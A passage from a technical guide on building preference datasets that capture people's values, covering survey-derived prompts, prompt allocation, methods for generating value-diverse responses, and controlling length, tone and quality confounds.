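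Randomly paired values are also not necessarily opposites, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues scored each value on its own scale. A builder who has already chosen an axis can use its two poles instead of random pairs.

### Deriving prompts from survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The researchers sorted its questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about what the world is like (whether elections are fair) and about personal practice (how often someone attends religious services), because the answers don't indicate what a model should recommend. Two coders making this judgement separately agreed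 on only 79.7% of the groups, a kappa of 0.65.

They then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For every person and question group, a language model received the person's demographic profile and answers and wrote five triplets. Each triplet had a request for advice in a specific situation, a response that fits the person's answers and a response that takes a contrasting position. A second step expanded both responses to the length of a normal chatbot answer. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets, though five for each combination of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would make 410,000.

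To check that the values had survived the conversion, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% using the generated responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. The spread of values within each country also stayed close to the original. The classifier's success is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the model writing the triplets knew each person's demographic profile and could have added national stereotypes. The researchers tried to keep stereotypes from affecting the test by using only the difference between the preferred and dispreferred responses, which removes anything the two share but not a stereotype that appears only in the preferred one.

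They also used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries, and compared the models' answers with national scores from GLOBE, an independent study of managers' values in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), whereas telling the model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%. In a blind comparison on prompts where the two models differed most, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's response more typical of their country 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone (58%) was not significant. The five models still differed from one another far less than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles.

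PLURAL is therefore a cheap source of prompts with a large value gap, based on real people's survey answers. However, the respondents never saw the responses. A model inferred their preferences from the survey answers, which may not predict the response someone would choose. A builder could use the same method to write prompts and response pairs, but pay annotators to choose between the responses.

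### Dividing a budget of 1,000 prompts

Suppose that a builder can afford 1,000 prompts for an axis from religious tradition to secular reason. They sort prompts by topic and by how much the value matters to the answer, using four levels:

- None: the same answer suits everyone.
- Possible: the value could affect the answer, but most answers would ignore it.
- Natural: both poles have a ready answer, and the user hasn't mentioned religion.
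- Explicit: the user asks about religion.

Five topics and four levels make 20 cells, so an even split puts 50 prompts in each. But three of the software cells are empty, because religion has no bearing on questions such as why a loop never ends. Prompts invented to fill those cells would not resemble anything people ask, so 150 prompts are left unassigned. The even split also puts 250 prompts at the level "none", where there can be no value gap. A few of these are worth keeping, since they would expose a generation method that inserts religion where it doesn't belong.

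A better allocation might look like this:

| Topic | None (20 per topic) | Possible (50 per topic) | Natural (125 per topic) | Explicit (50 per topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement and illness | How do I register a death? | What should I take to a friend in hospital? | Help me write a eulogy for my uncle. | Will I see my father again after I die? |
| Family | What is a second cousin? | Suggest names for a baby girl. | How should we celebrate our son's birth? | Should we bring up our children in my faith? |
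| Work and study | How do I number the pages of an essay? | How can I stop procrastinating? | My job pays well but feels pointless. What should I do? | Should I refuse shifts on my day of worship? |
| Travel and food | How far is 40 kilometres in miles? | Plan a weekend in Rome. | Where could I spend a week thinking about my life? | Should I pray at a shrine if I'm not a believer? |
| Software | Why does my loop never end? | Empty | Empty | Empty |

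The totals are 100, 200, 500 and 200. Half the prompts are at the "natural" level, where annotators can reveal a preference for religion even though the prompt doesn't mention it. If a cell runs short of sensible prompts, as the one for explicit questions about travel might well do, the builder can make up the shortfall with prompts at the same level in another topic.

Software questions appear only at the level "none", so the builder should leave them out when comparing levels. Otherwise, anything specific to software questions would look like an effect of value relevance.

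### Prompts that produce misleading choices

A prompt's topic is easy to label but is an unreliable sign of the value at stake. Selecting by topic can bring in prompts on which the value may make little difference, such as the factual questions about immigration in PRISM. A preference measured on one topic also may not hold on others. Someone may want prayer in a reply about grief but not in a reply about careers, so estimating w only from grief prompts would exaggerate how much religion they want in general. Some topics also don't offer two positions worth comparing. In V-PRISM, the poles for "race and racism" are support for racism and opposition to it, and few developers would want to offer users that choice.

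Leading questions cause a different problem. Bhatia and colleagues also generated pairs of opposed responses, and one of their prompts was "What can we do to fight climate change?" The response in favour of climate action lists things to do. The response against it has to dispute the question first, and turns to the economic costs of climate policy. An annotator may pick the list only because it answers the question. By contrast, supporters and opponents of the death penalty can answer "How do you think we should handle violent criminals?" equally directly.

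People do ask leading questions, so a builder may want to keep some. The builder can write a neutral version of each prompt and one leaning towards each pole, an approach suggested by the leading versions that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote. If annotators choose the religious response more often when the prompt leans towards religion, the difference shows how much of their choice comes from wanting the model to go along with the user.

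Contentious prompts also draw refusals. If one response refuses and the other gives a traditional answer, an annotator may choose the traditional one only out of annoyance at the refusal. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals significantly lowered a response's rating, and did so more than phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Refusals can also be mistaken for moderation. Bhatia and colleagues examined conversations on V-PRISM's topics in WildChat, a collection of real chats with OpenAI's models, and found that 72.3% took a neutral stance. In a sample of 500 of the neutral ones, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer. They attribute this to GPT-3.5, an early model that refused readily, so newer models may refuse less often.

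A trial run before labelling will show which prompts the generating model refuses, and whether it refuses more at one pole than the other. Some of these prompts may work if reworded. Dropping the rest will leave some subjects with less coverage, because refusals cluster in particular subjects. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that their scenarios underrepresent real biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many requests to generate such scenarios. A builder who drops refused prompts should record how many each topic loses, since the gaps will limit what can be learned from the dataset about people's values on those topics.

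## Generating responses that differ in the value

Most builders use independent sampling, drawing each response from one model or several without regard to the rest of the candidate set (the responses an annotator chooses among). This produces a varied set only if the models' ordinary answers already vary in the value, and they rarely vary enough on the axes researchers have measured.

### What models answer by default

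After their trial on Remesh, Zhang and colleagues put the same 60 everyday prompts to 15,000 people and 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the trial's five countries, matching the country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, each with four short responses written by Llama-3.3-70B, and picked a favourite for each. The researchers had selected three of the four responses by hand to cover the two poles of a value axis and a balanced position. The fourth was the default response, which a model gives when nobody asks it to express a particular value.

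A person's score on an axis was the average over the responses they chose, where a response counted as 1 if it was at the secular-rational or self-expression pole and 0 if it was at the opposite pole. Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of poles.

The models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and a language model compared every answer with the balanced response that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each axis.

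The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, with somewhat more spread. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that translating responses between languages might produce more varied values, but they haven't tried it.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. It leaves out every choice of the default response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. That left the average American with only five or six choices to determine a position on two axes, and with so few, people with identical tastes can get quite different scores. The scoring also moves the models towards the extremes, because an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response usually counts as fully secular. But these problems don't explain why all 21 models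 lean the same way, which is the finding that matters most for generating responses.

Adding randomness doesn't reliably make responses differ more in the value. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word; at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and also tried lower settings, and found that the range of values did not grow steadily as temperature rose. When they gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The replies showed hardly any difference in attitude to putting off work, though their wording varied.

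### More draws and more models

Coverage is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a given pole. With four independent draws from one model, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values across the 21 models. Suppose that every draw has the same chance p of being traditional, whatever the prompt. All four draws miss with probability (1 − p)⁴, so

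1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15, which gives p = 1 − 0.85^(1/4) ≈ 0.04.

The builder needs 23 draws to reach 60% coverage, since 23 is the smallest n for which 0.96ⁿ is at most 0.40. An annotator who read all 23 would find about one traditional response. For survival values, the chance per draw is about 8.5%, so 53% coverage would take nine draws.

23 draws is a minimum, enough only if every prompt has the same chance of getting a traditional reply. Any variation between prompts raises the number needed. If half the prompts never got a traditional reply and the other half got one 30% of the time, the average would still be 15%, but coverage could never exceed 50%, however many responses the builder drew.

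Builders often draw from several models instead, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM. This helps less if the models resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests from real chats, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They sampled 50 answers per request from each model and compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity near 1 indicates that two texts mean much the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a single model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

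These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas in answer to the same prompt also exceeded 0.8, since such answers share a topic and a format. The pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

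Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river. There were 37 different comparisons in total, and 26 of them appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors at once. Most of those responses came from five models, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a model giving a single answer tends to give its most likely one, and that asking for several together produces a wider range.

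Neither study measured values, and two replies about grief can have similar embeddings even when only one mentions God. The evidence on values comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that responses from a single model asked for variety were much more useful for teaching value preferences than PRISM's responses from 21 models.

### Asking for diverse values in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues call their alternative negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a candidate set makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single instruction that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and asks for a marker at the start of each. The model writes the four in sequence, so each can depend on the earlier ones, which isn't possible when the builder samples each response separately.

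On the 60 everyday prompts, this raised average coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, without reducing coverage of the opposite poles. The instruction names none of these values. The models could evidently write such responses but didn't do so by default.

Coverage would also rise to about 60% if the instruction gave each response an independent 20% chance of being traditional, so the rise doesn't show that the responses are negatively correlated. A builder can distinguish the two cases by counting the sets with more than one traditional response. These would make up about 19% of sets if the responses were independent, and should be rarer if they are negatively correlated. Coverage is the same in both cases, but repeated traditional responses take places that other values could fill.

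The main weakness of this method is that the builder doesn't control which values the responses express. On the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's replies said that slowing down for a conversation is valuable in itself, and another offered to talk through the task the user was avoiding. These replies differ in values, but the difference concerns productivity and rest more than religion or security. Qwen2.5-72B did worse, since all four of its replies said a chat would be fine. A builder interested in one particular axis, such as tradition, would still find no traditional response in about 40% of sets.

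With the first version of the instruction, some models' replies also included an explicit statement of the value. One of Llama's replies began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds odd from a chatbot and lets the annotator see what is being compared. To generate responses for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told the model to leave out such openings and make each response self-contained.

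More elaborate instructions may not add much. Verbalized sampling asks a model to list several responses along with the probability of each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for all the answers in one prompt, using questions that have many valid answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers per question, the simple request achieved 92.8% coverage of the answers, compared with 87.2% for verbalized sampling. With the smaller Llama 8B, verbalized sampling was ahead by about one point. The test didn't involve values, but it gives a builder little reason to start with the more complicated prompt.

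### Naming the axis or the pole

Zhang and colleagues needed more control for their survey because each candidate set had to contain known positions. They therefore named the axis in their prompt to Llama-3.3-70B and asked for four short answers reflecting different perspectives on it. They did this for all four candidate axes and kept three labelled responses per prompt, so they generated 960 responses and kept 180. Generating that many short responses takes little compute, but reading and comparing them takes time, and a dataset with thousands of prompts would need either many readers or an automatic check.

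A builder who wants still more control can write a separate instruction for each pole. The codebook definition is a better basis for this than the pole's name, since a model given only the word "survival" may write about staying alive, as in the reply about protective magic. For the axis from parental authority to reasoned judgement, one instruction might read:

> Answer the user's request. If your advice concerns a disagreement with a parent, treat the fact that they are a parent as a reason to defer to them. Don't name this principle, exaggerate it or argue against other views.

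The instruction for the other pole would change only the second sentence, and a third instruction would ask for a balanced response. The builder then knows which pole each response was meant to express, but not whether the response actually expresses it.

Explicit instructions increase the risk of caricature, because a model asked for a traditional reply may put tradition into every sentence. They may also cause more refusals, since the model has to adopt a position that its developer trained it to avoid. If the request is only for diverse values, the model can choose four uncontroversial ones and leave out the contested one. This omission doesn't look like a refusal, so the builder can detect it only by measuring coverage.

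### Viewpoints first, responses second

A builder who doesn't know the relevant positions in advance can ask a model for them. OpenAI did this in the study behind CoVal, in which participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 contested prompts. OpenAI's two accounts of the study describe these responses differently. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), three covered different realistic opinions on how best to answer, and the fourth was an additional response from GPT-4o. In the later account that accompanies CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues write that a model generated different views of the ideal answer and then responses simulating those views, and that they picked four of these responses at random.

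The difference affects what one can learn from the rankings. If every set includes a default GPT-4o response, the rankings show how often people prefer an opinionated response to it. If each set instead has four random viewpoints, some sets would have no default, and some might miss a whole side of the debate. Both accounts could be true if, for example, the default response was added to the pool before the random selection, but anyone using the data should check whether every set includes the default before treating it as a baseline.

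One CoVal prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. The first response lists environmental, health and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the individual. Another defends personal choice, a third defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and the fourth says people should definitively stop because cows suffer. These responses cover a wider range of reasons than a dataset builder would get from a single axis, such as one between animal welfare and tradition.

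But the responses also differ in how forcefully they tell people what to do. Of the 14 people who judged this prompt, 13 gave first place to one of the two responses that emphasise individual choice, and nine marked the response against beef as unacceptable. Several objected that an AI shouldn't give orders or impose an opinion. Their rankings are therefore weak evidence of how much they care about animals. A response that argued for giving up beef in the same tone as the others might have done better. Asking a model to simulate a viewpoint makes such differences in tone likely, because the model may imitate the viewpoint's most committed supporters.

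### Rewriting an answer for a persona

An earlier method starts from a description of a person. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built 1,586 fictional profiles from US census records, adding personality traits, core values and habits. They avoided ordinary sampling because they expected heavily trained models to give answers with limited diversity. Instead, they took each pair in three steps:

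1. They drew a profile and a question at random, the question coming from a filtered set of 3,868 PRISM prompts.
2. GPT-4 answered the question without seeing the profile.
3. GPT-4 saw the profile and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values.

They recorded the rewritten answer as preferred, without asking anyone. This produced 317,200 pairs. When a model played the profiled person and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

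That check is weak evidence about people, because GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged them. GPT-4 might also favour any second draft. In a separate test, 80 participants acted out 20 of the profiles, and GPT-4's choices agreed well with theirs (kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8). But the participants were also guessing what a fictional person would want, so the test shows that their guesses were similar to GPT-4's, and both may reflect a stereotype.

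A builder can still use the rewriting method and have real annotators choose, but it controls a single axis poorly. A profile specifies age, income, religion, hobbies and much else, and the rewrite can reflect any of these. Castricato and colleagues removed attributes one at a time and found that none dominated the choices, so a devout profile doesn't guarantee a religious answer. A builder who cares about religion can more simply ask for an answer that differs in religion.

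PLURAL involves less guesswork because it starts from real survey answers. It also pairs opposed responses, whereas every pair in *PERSONA* contains a default response and a personalised one. Agarwal and colleagues checked the results by hand for generic stereotypes, which seems a sensible precaution whenever a model writes on behalf of a demographic group.

### Generating many responses and selecting a few

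The methods described so far try to vary the responses during generation. Another option is to gather a large pool of responses and pick a varied set from it. One advantage is that every response can be one that someone wrote naturally.

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, used comments from Reddit, the discussion site. They wanted sets of about four comments on the same post to test whether a model can predict which one a community prefers. They first removed near-duplicates and applied maximal marginal relevance, a method that repeatedly chooses the comment with the highest value of

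λ × (similarity to the post) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to a comment already chosen),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety. They then drew comments from low, middle and high bands of popularity and from different emotional tones, and rejected any comment with a similarity of 0.8 or more to one already in the set. The result was 12,149 sets from 6,919 communities. However, popularity, tone and wording aren't values, and two comments can differ on all three while taking the same position on religion.

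*TaP* (2025) applies the idea to models, collecting answers to each prompt from 65 of them. To reduce the 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, an algorithm sorted the answers into five clusters by embedding. The researchers kept the most central answer from each cluster, except in GPT-4's cluster, where they always kept GPT-4's answer, leaving 10 pairs to compare. For 1,000 prompts, this method would generate 65,000 responses and discard 60,000.

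If each of the 65 responses had a 4% chance of being traditional, as estimated earlier, about 93% of pools would contain at least one traditional response, but a typical pool would have only two or three. Unless these were distinct enough to form their own cluster, they would join a larger cluster of secular replies, whose most central reply would almost certainly be secular. Selecting for general variety can therefore lose the rare pole that the builder generated so many responses to find.

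A determinantal point process is a more principled way to select a varied set. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) gives the standard definition. A matrix L holds the similarity between every two responses in the pool, and the probability of choosing a set A is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to A. For two responses, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) writes this out as

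L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂L₂₁.

If L₁₁ and L₂₂ are both 1, two responses with a similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while two with a similarity of 0.3 have a determinant of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The second pair is nearly five times as likely to enter the set. The selections are negatively correlated, since choosing one response lowers the chance of choosing another like it.

Selection methods of this kind can't make up for a poor pool of responses. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests two of them on ambiguous requests with known interpretations. On average, the pools contained at most 42% of the interpretations, and the methods recovered just over half of what the pools contained. The result also depends on which differences the embedding captures. As a simple test, the paper recommends editing a text only in the respect that matters and checking whether the embedding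 separates the two versions. For a value axis, the two versions could be a condolence note with and without a mention of prayer.

With only one axis, a builder doesn't need the determinant. They can score each response in the pool on the axis and keep one near each pole and one near the middle. A determinantal point process is more useful when a set has to vary on several axes at once. The similarities in L should then come from the value scores rather than a general embedding.

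### Comparing the methods

The table gives the approximate amount of generation needed for a set of four responses.

| Method | Generation per prompt | Control over the value | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Four separate calls to a model | None | Four versions of the default response |
| One request for diverse values | One call | Low, because the model picks the values | The pole of interest is missing |
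| One instruction per pole | One call per response | High | Caricature or refusal |
| Viewpoints first | One call for the viewpoints, then one per response | Moderate, but the viewpoints may not lie on one axis | Responses that lecture the user |
| Persona rewriting | One default response, then one call per persona | Low for any single value | Stereotypes, with many things changing at once |
| Generate many and select | Dozens of calls, plus scoring | High if the pool contains both poles and the scores measure the value | The pole is missing from the pool |

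Generating responses usually costs less than annotating them. Annotators for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so a method that saves a few model calls but leaves 40% of sets without a response at the intended pole wastes more money than it saves.

For a dataset about one chosen axis, separate instructions for each pole seem the best starting point. The builder can generate two or three responses for each pole and keep the least exaggerated. A general request for diverse values suits a dataset meant to capture whatever people disagree about. It is also useful in a trial, since it may bring out a value the builder hadn't considered.

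### Community Alignment and its default response

Zhang and colleagues chose the general request for Community Alignment, which they collected in two waves between April and October 2025. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries as the survey, compared with 27,172 in PRISM. About two thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told annotators to judge by their own opinions rather than what the company might want, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, enough to infer something about that person's preferences.

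The annotators aren't representative of their countries' populations. The written instructions were in English, which favoured educated people, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match national targets.

Each conversation lasts two to four turns, and the annotator chooses among four responses at every turn. In later turns, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four together when asked for diverse values. In the first turn, it wrote only three that way, and the fourth was its default response. Coverage in the first turn is therefore probably lower than the 60% and 53% measured with four varied responses.

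The default response is worth including because it shows whether people want a change at all. Suppose annotators see only specially written responses and choose the spiritual one more often than the secular one. They might still have preferred the default to both, in which case training on their choices would make the model worse for them. In the survey, people picked the default between 35% and 61% of the time, so this is a realistic possibility.

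Including the default response also makes the choices harder to interpret. The default usually leans secular-rational, so a set with one response at each pole, a balanced one and a default often has two secular options. An annotator choosing at random from such a set would pick a secular response half the time and a traditional one a quarter of the time, so an analyst has to fit a model to the individual responses instead of just counting how often each pole wins. The default also came from a different instruction. It told the model to keep its responses short, while the request for diverse values didn't mention length, so some annotators may have chosen or rejected the default for its length.

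## Keeping length, tone and quality from varying with the value

A confound such as length can mislead even when it doesn't vary with the value in every pair, for example when the traditional reply is usually longer, warmer or clumsier than the secular one.

### How length can look like a preference for tradition

Suppose annotators don't care whether a reply is traditional or secular, but pick the longer of two replies 65% of the time. Suppose also that the traditional reply is longer in 80% of pairs.

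| | Share of pairs | Traditional reply wins | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional reply is longer | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Traditional reply is shorter | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| All pairs | 100% | | 59% |

The traditional reply wins 59% of the choices although nobody prefers tradition. With 1,000 comparisons the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the result would look like a clear finding. If the traditional reply is longer in exactly half the pairs, it wins 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 35% = 50% of the choices.

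Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose that choices depend on the value gap Δv with weight w and on the length difference Δl with weight u. An analyst who leaves length out will estimate the weight on the value as approximately

w + u × Cov(Δv, Δl) / Var(Δv).

The fraction is the length difference that typically comes with one unit of value gap. The bias disappears if annotators don't care about length (u = 0) or if length doesn't vary with the value (the covariance is zero). The dataset builder can't change what annotators care about but can change the covariance.

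To apply the formula to the example, let Δv be +1 when response A is the traditional one and −1 when B is, and let Δl be +1 when A is longer and −1 when B is. If A is the traditional response in half the pairs, the fraction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Length moves the chance of winning 15 points above or below 50%, so the false effect of tradition is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. The formula is exact for linear regression and only approximate for the Bradley-Terry model, but here it gives a weight of 0.37, close to the 0.36 from fitting the model.

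The numbers are invented, but effects of this size occur in practice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection that many reward models train on. When only one of the two responses used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, had a language model label the tone of responses, and those with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

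Reward models can exaggerate such patterns. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs edited to differ mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness to test four reward models trained on Skywork. On average, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the models' (+0.36).

An ordinary test set may not reveal the problem, because it usually contains the same confound as the training data. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) simulated choices that depended on a response's truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two qualities were negatively correlated, accuracy fell from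 64.5% to 57.8%. It was already down to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

### Matching length, format and quality

The simplest remedy is to pair similar responses. The builder can generate several responses at each pole of the value axis, using the same instructions about length and format, and pair those closest in length. The relative difference in length matters more than the difference in words. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, divide the difference in length by the combined length. By that measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The responses should also appear on the annotator's screen at the same time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for loading time, among other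 things, when ranking models by users' votes.

Matching works only for features the builder measures, though an audit with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding recurring features in text, can reveal others. Forcing a match can also create a new difference. If the secular reply needs 60 words and the traditional one needs 100, padding the secular reply makes it worse, and the pair then differs in quality instead of length. It is better to discard that pair and generate another.

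Quality needs a minimum standard as well as a match, because two equally bad replies make a poor comparison. The best evidence on this comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*. They had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, built sets of preference pairs with different scores, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO, and averaged the results over several benchmarks:

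- Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, although the gaps between chosen and rejected responses were similar.
- Pairs with a gap of two or three points beat pairs with a gap of one by 1.29 points, and pairs with a gap of four or more by 5.42.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also found that very small gaps work badly, and that using the worst of many responses as the rejected one works less well than using a moderately poor one.

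For a dataset about values, the finding on absolute quality is the more useful of the two. He and colleagues wanted a quality gap because they were teaching quality, but someone building a dataset about religion wants responses that differ in religion and as little as possible in quality. The study's results also don't show that a moderate value gap is best, since the scores measured general quality and the benchmarks tested skills such as reasoning and coding.

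A reasonable rule is to drop any response that scores below 8 and any pair whose scores differ by more than one point. But the scoring model may be biased toward secular responses and give traditional ones lower scores for being traditional. To check for this, the builder can compare how many responses the rule removes at each end of the value axis, and ask people who hold the less common view to review a sample of the removed responses.

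He and colleagues also tested taking all the chosen responses from one source and all the rejected ones from another. Performance fell from 29.4 to 23.4 when the model being trained had written every chosen response, and to 15.9 when it had written every rejected one. They suggest that the model learned superficial signs of who wrote the text. A similar shortcut could arise if one model writes all the traditional replies and another writes all the secular ones, so each model should write both kinds.

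### Rewriting a response twice

Two responses can match more closely if a model writes one and then produces the other by editing only the value. But models also make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. If a builder pairs an original secular reply with a rewritten traditional one, the traditional reply has also been copy-edited, and annotators may prefer it for that reason.

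Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time. For a value axis, the steps would be:

1. Start with a secular reply.
2. Ask a model to make it traditional and change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to make the traditional version secular again and change nothing else.
4. Compare the two rewritten versions, and set the original aside.

Both versions have now been through the model, so its habitual corrections appear in each and cancel out.

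Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. In one example, the first rewrite raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6 by removing the typos, and the second left it at −5.6. Comparing originals with single rewrites therefore produced a false penalty for vowels, which grew as the researchers added more typos. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect near zero however many typos they added. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

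The proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature of interest. The first assumption is doubtful for values. A model may add a sentence when it makes a reply religious and delete one when it makes it secular, or it may write about faith in a more solemn tone. Such changes don't cancel, however many times the model rewrites the text, so the builder still has to compare the length and tone of the finished versions.

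If every pair starts from a secular reply, the secular version is always rewritten one more time than the traditional one. The builder can balance this by starting half the pairs from a traditional reply.

Like the instructions for generating responses, the rewriting instruction should use the codebook definition and not just the pole's name.

RATE was designed to test reward models, but Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to make pairs for people to judge. They found that structured formatting was more strongly related to people's choices in these pairs than in ordinary data, possibly because it stood out when little else differed. The same could happen with values. An annotator who sees two nearly identical condolence notes, one of which mentions God, may choose based on their view of religion instead of which note they would rather receive.

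### Balancing across pairs and adjusting afterwards

It may be enough to balance length across the dataset, so that each pole has the longer reply equally often, rather than match it within every pair. If the traditional reply is longer in 800 of 1,000 pairs, the builder can restore the balance by discarding 600 of those pairs, which wastes data, or by regenerating 300 of them so that the secular reply is longer. Orthogonal designs extend this idea to several features at once. The balance should also hold within each topic. Otherwise, traditional replies might be longer on grief and shorter on careers, and annotators who prefer longer replies would appear to favor tradition only on grief.

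Balancing removes the bias from the average, but the remaining length differences within pairs add noise. Suppose annotators would choose a traditional reply over a secular one of equal length 65% of the time, and that length matters to them as much as before. In balanced pairs, the traditional reply would win about 64% of the time. This drop is small, but it grows as length matters more to annotators.

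An analyst can also adjust for differences after collecting the labels. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this for Chatbot Arena by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. For a value axis, the equivalent is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w·Δv + u₁·Δlength + u₂·Δheadings + u₃·Δlists + …).

The weight w then describes the effect of the value when the other features are equal. In the opening example, the adjustment amounts to averaging the 65% and 35% win rates equally, which gives 50%. On Chatbot Arena, the same adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added tone and emojis to the adjustment and reported a coefficient of 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headings.

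Adjustment reduces precision when the features are closely related. If the value gap and the length difference have correlation ρ, a builder using linear regression needs about 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features. In the example ρ is 0.6, so the builder needs 56% more. If the traditional reply were longer in 95% of pairs, ρ would be 0.9 and the builder would need more than five times as many.

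Researchers may also adjust for the wrong thing. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, and that longer answers may really be better, for instance because they show their reasoning. But in comparisons of answers to medical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were longer but not correspondingly better on the criteria that matter for safety.

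Adjusting the analysis also doesn't change the dataset, so a developer who trains a reward model on the original choices will still teach it to reward length. Repairing the reward model later is possible but imprecise. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had more of an unwanted feature. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose for structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%) because the correction went too far. It is therefore better to balance the responses before collecting labels and adjust only for the differences that remain.

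None of these remedies helps if different kinds of annotators judge different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with HH-RLHF, which has separate prompts for testing helpfulness and harmlessness. When annotators who cared about helpfulness saw only the helpfulness prompts and those who cared about harmlessness saw only the harmlessness prompts, reward models predicted each group's choices on the other group's prompts with less than 55% accuracy. Mixing the prompts improved accuracy, which is another reason to assign at least some prompts at random.

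### Values that change together

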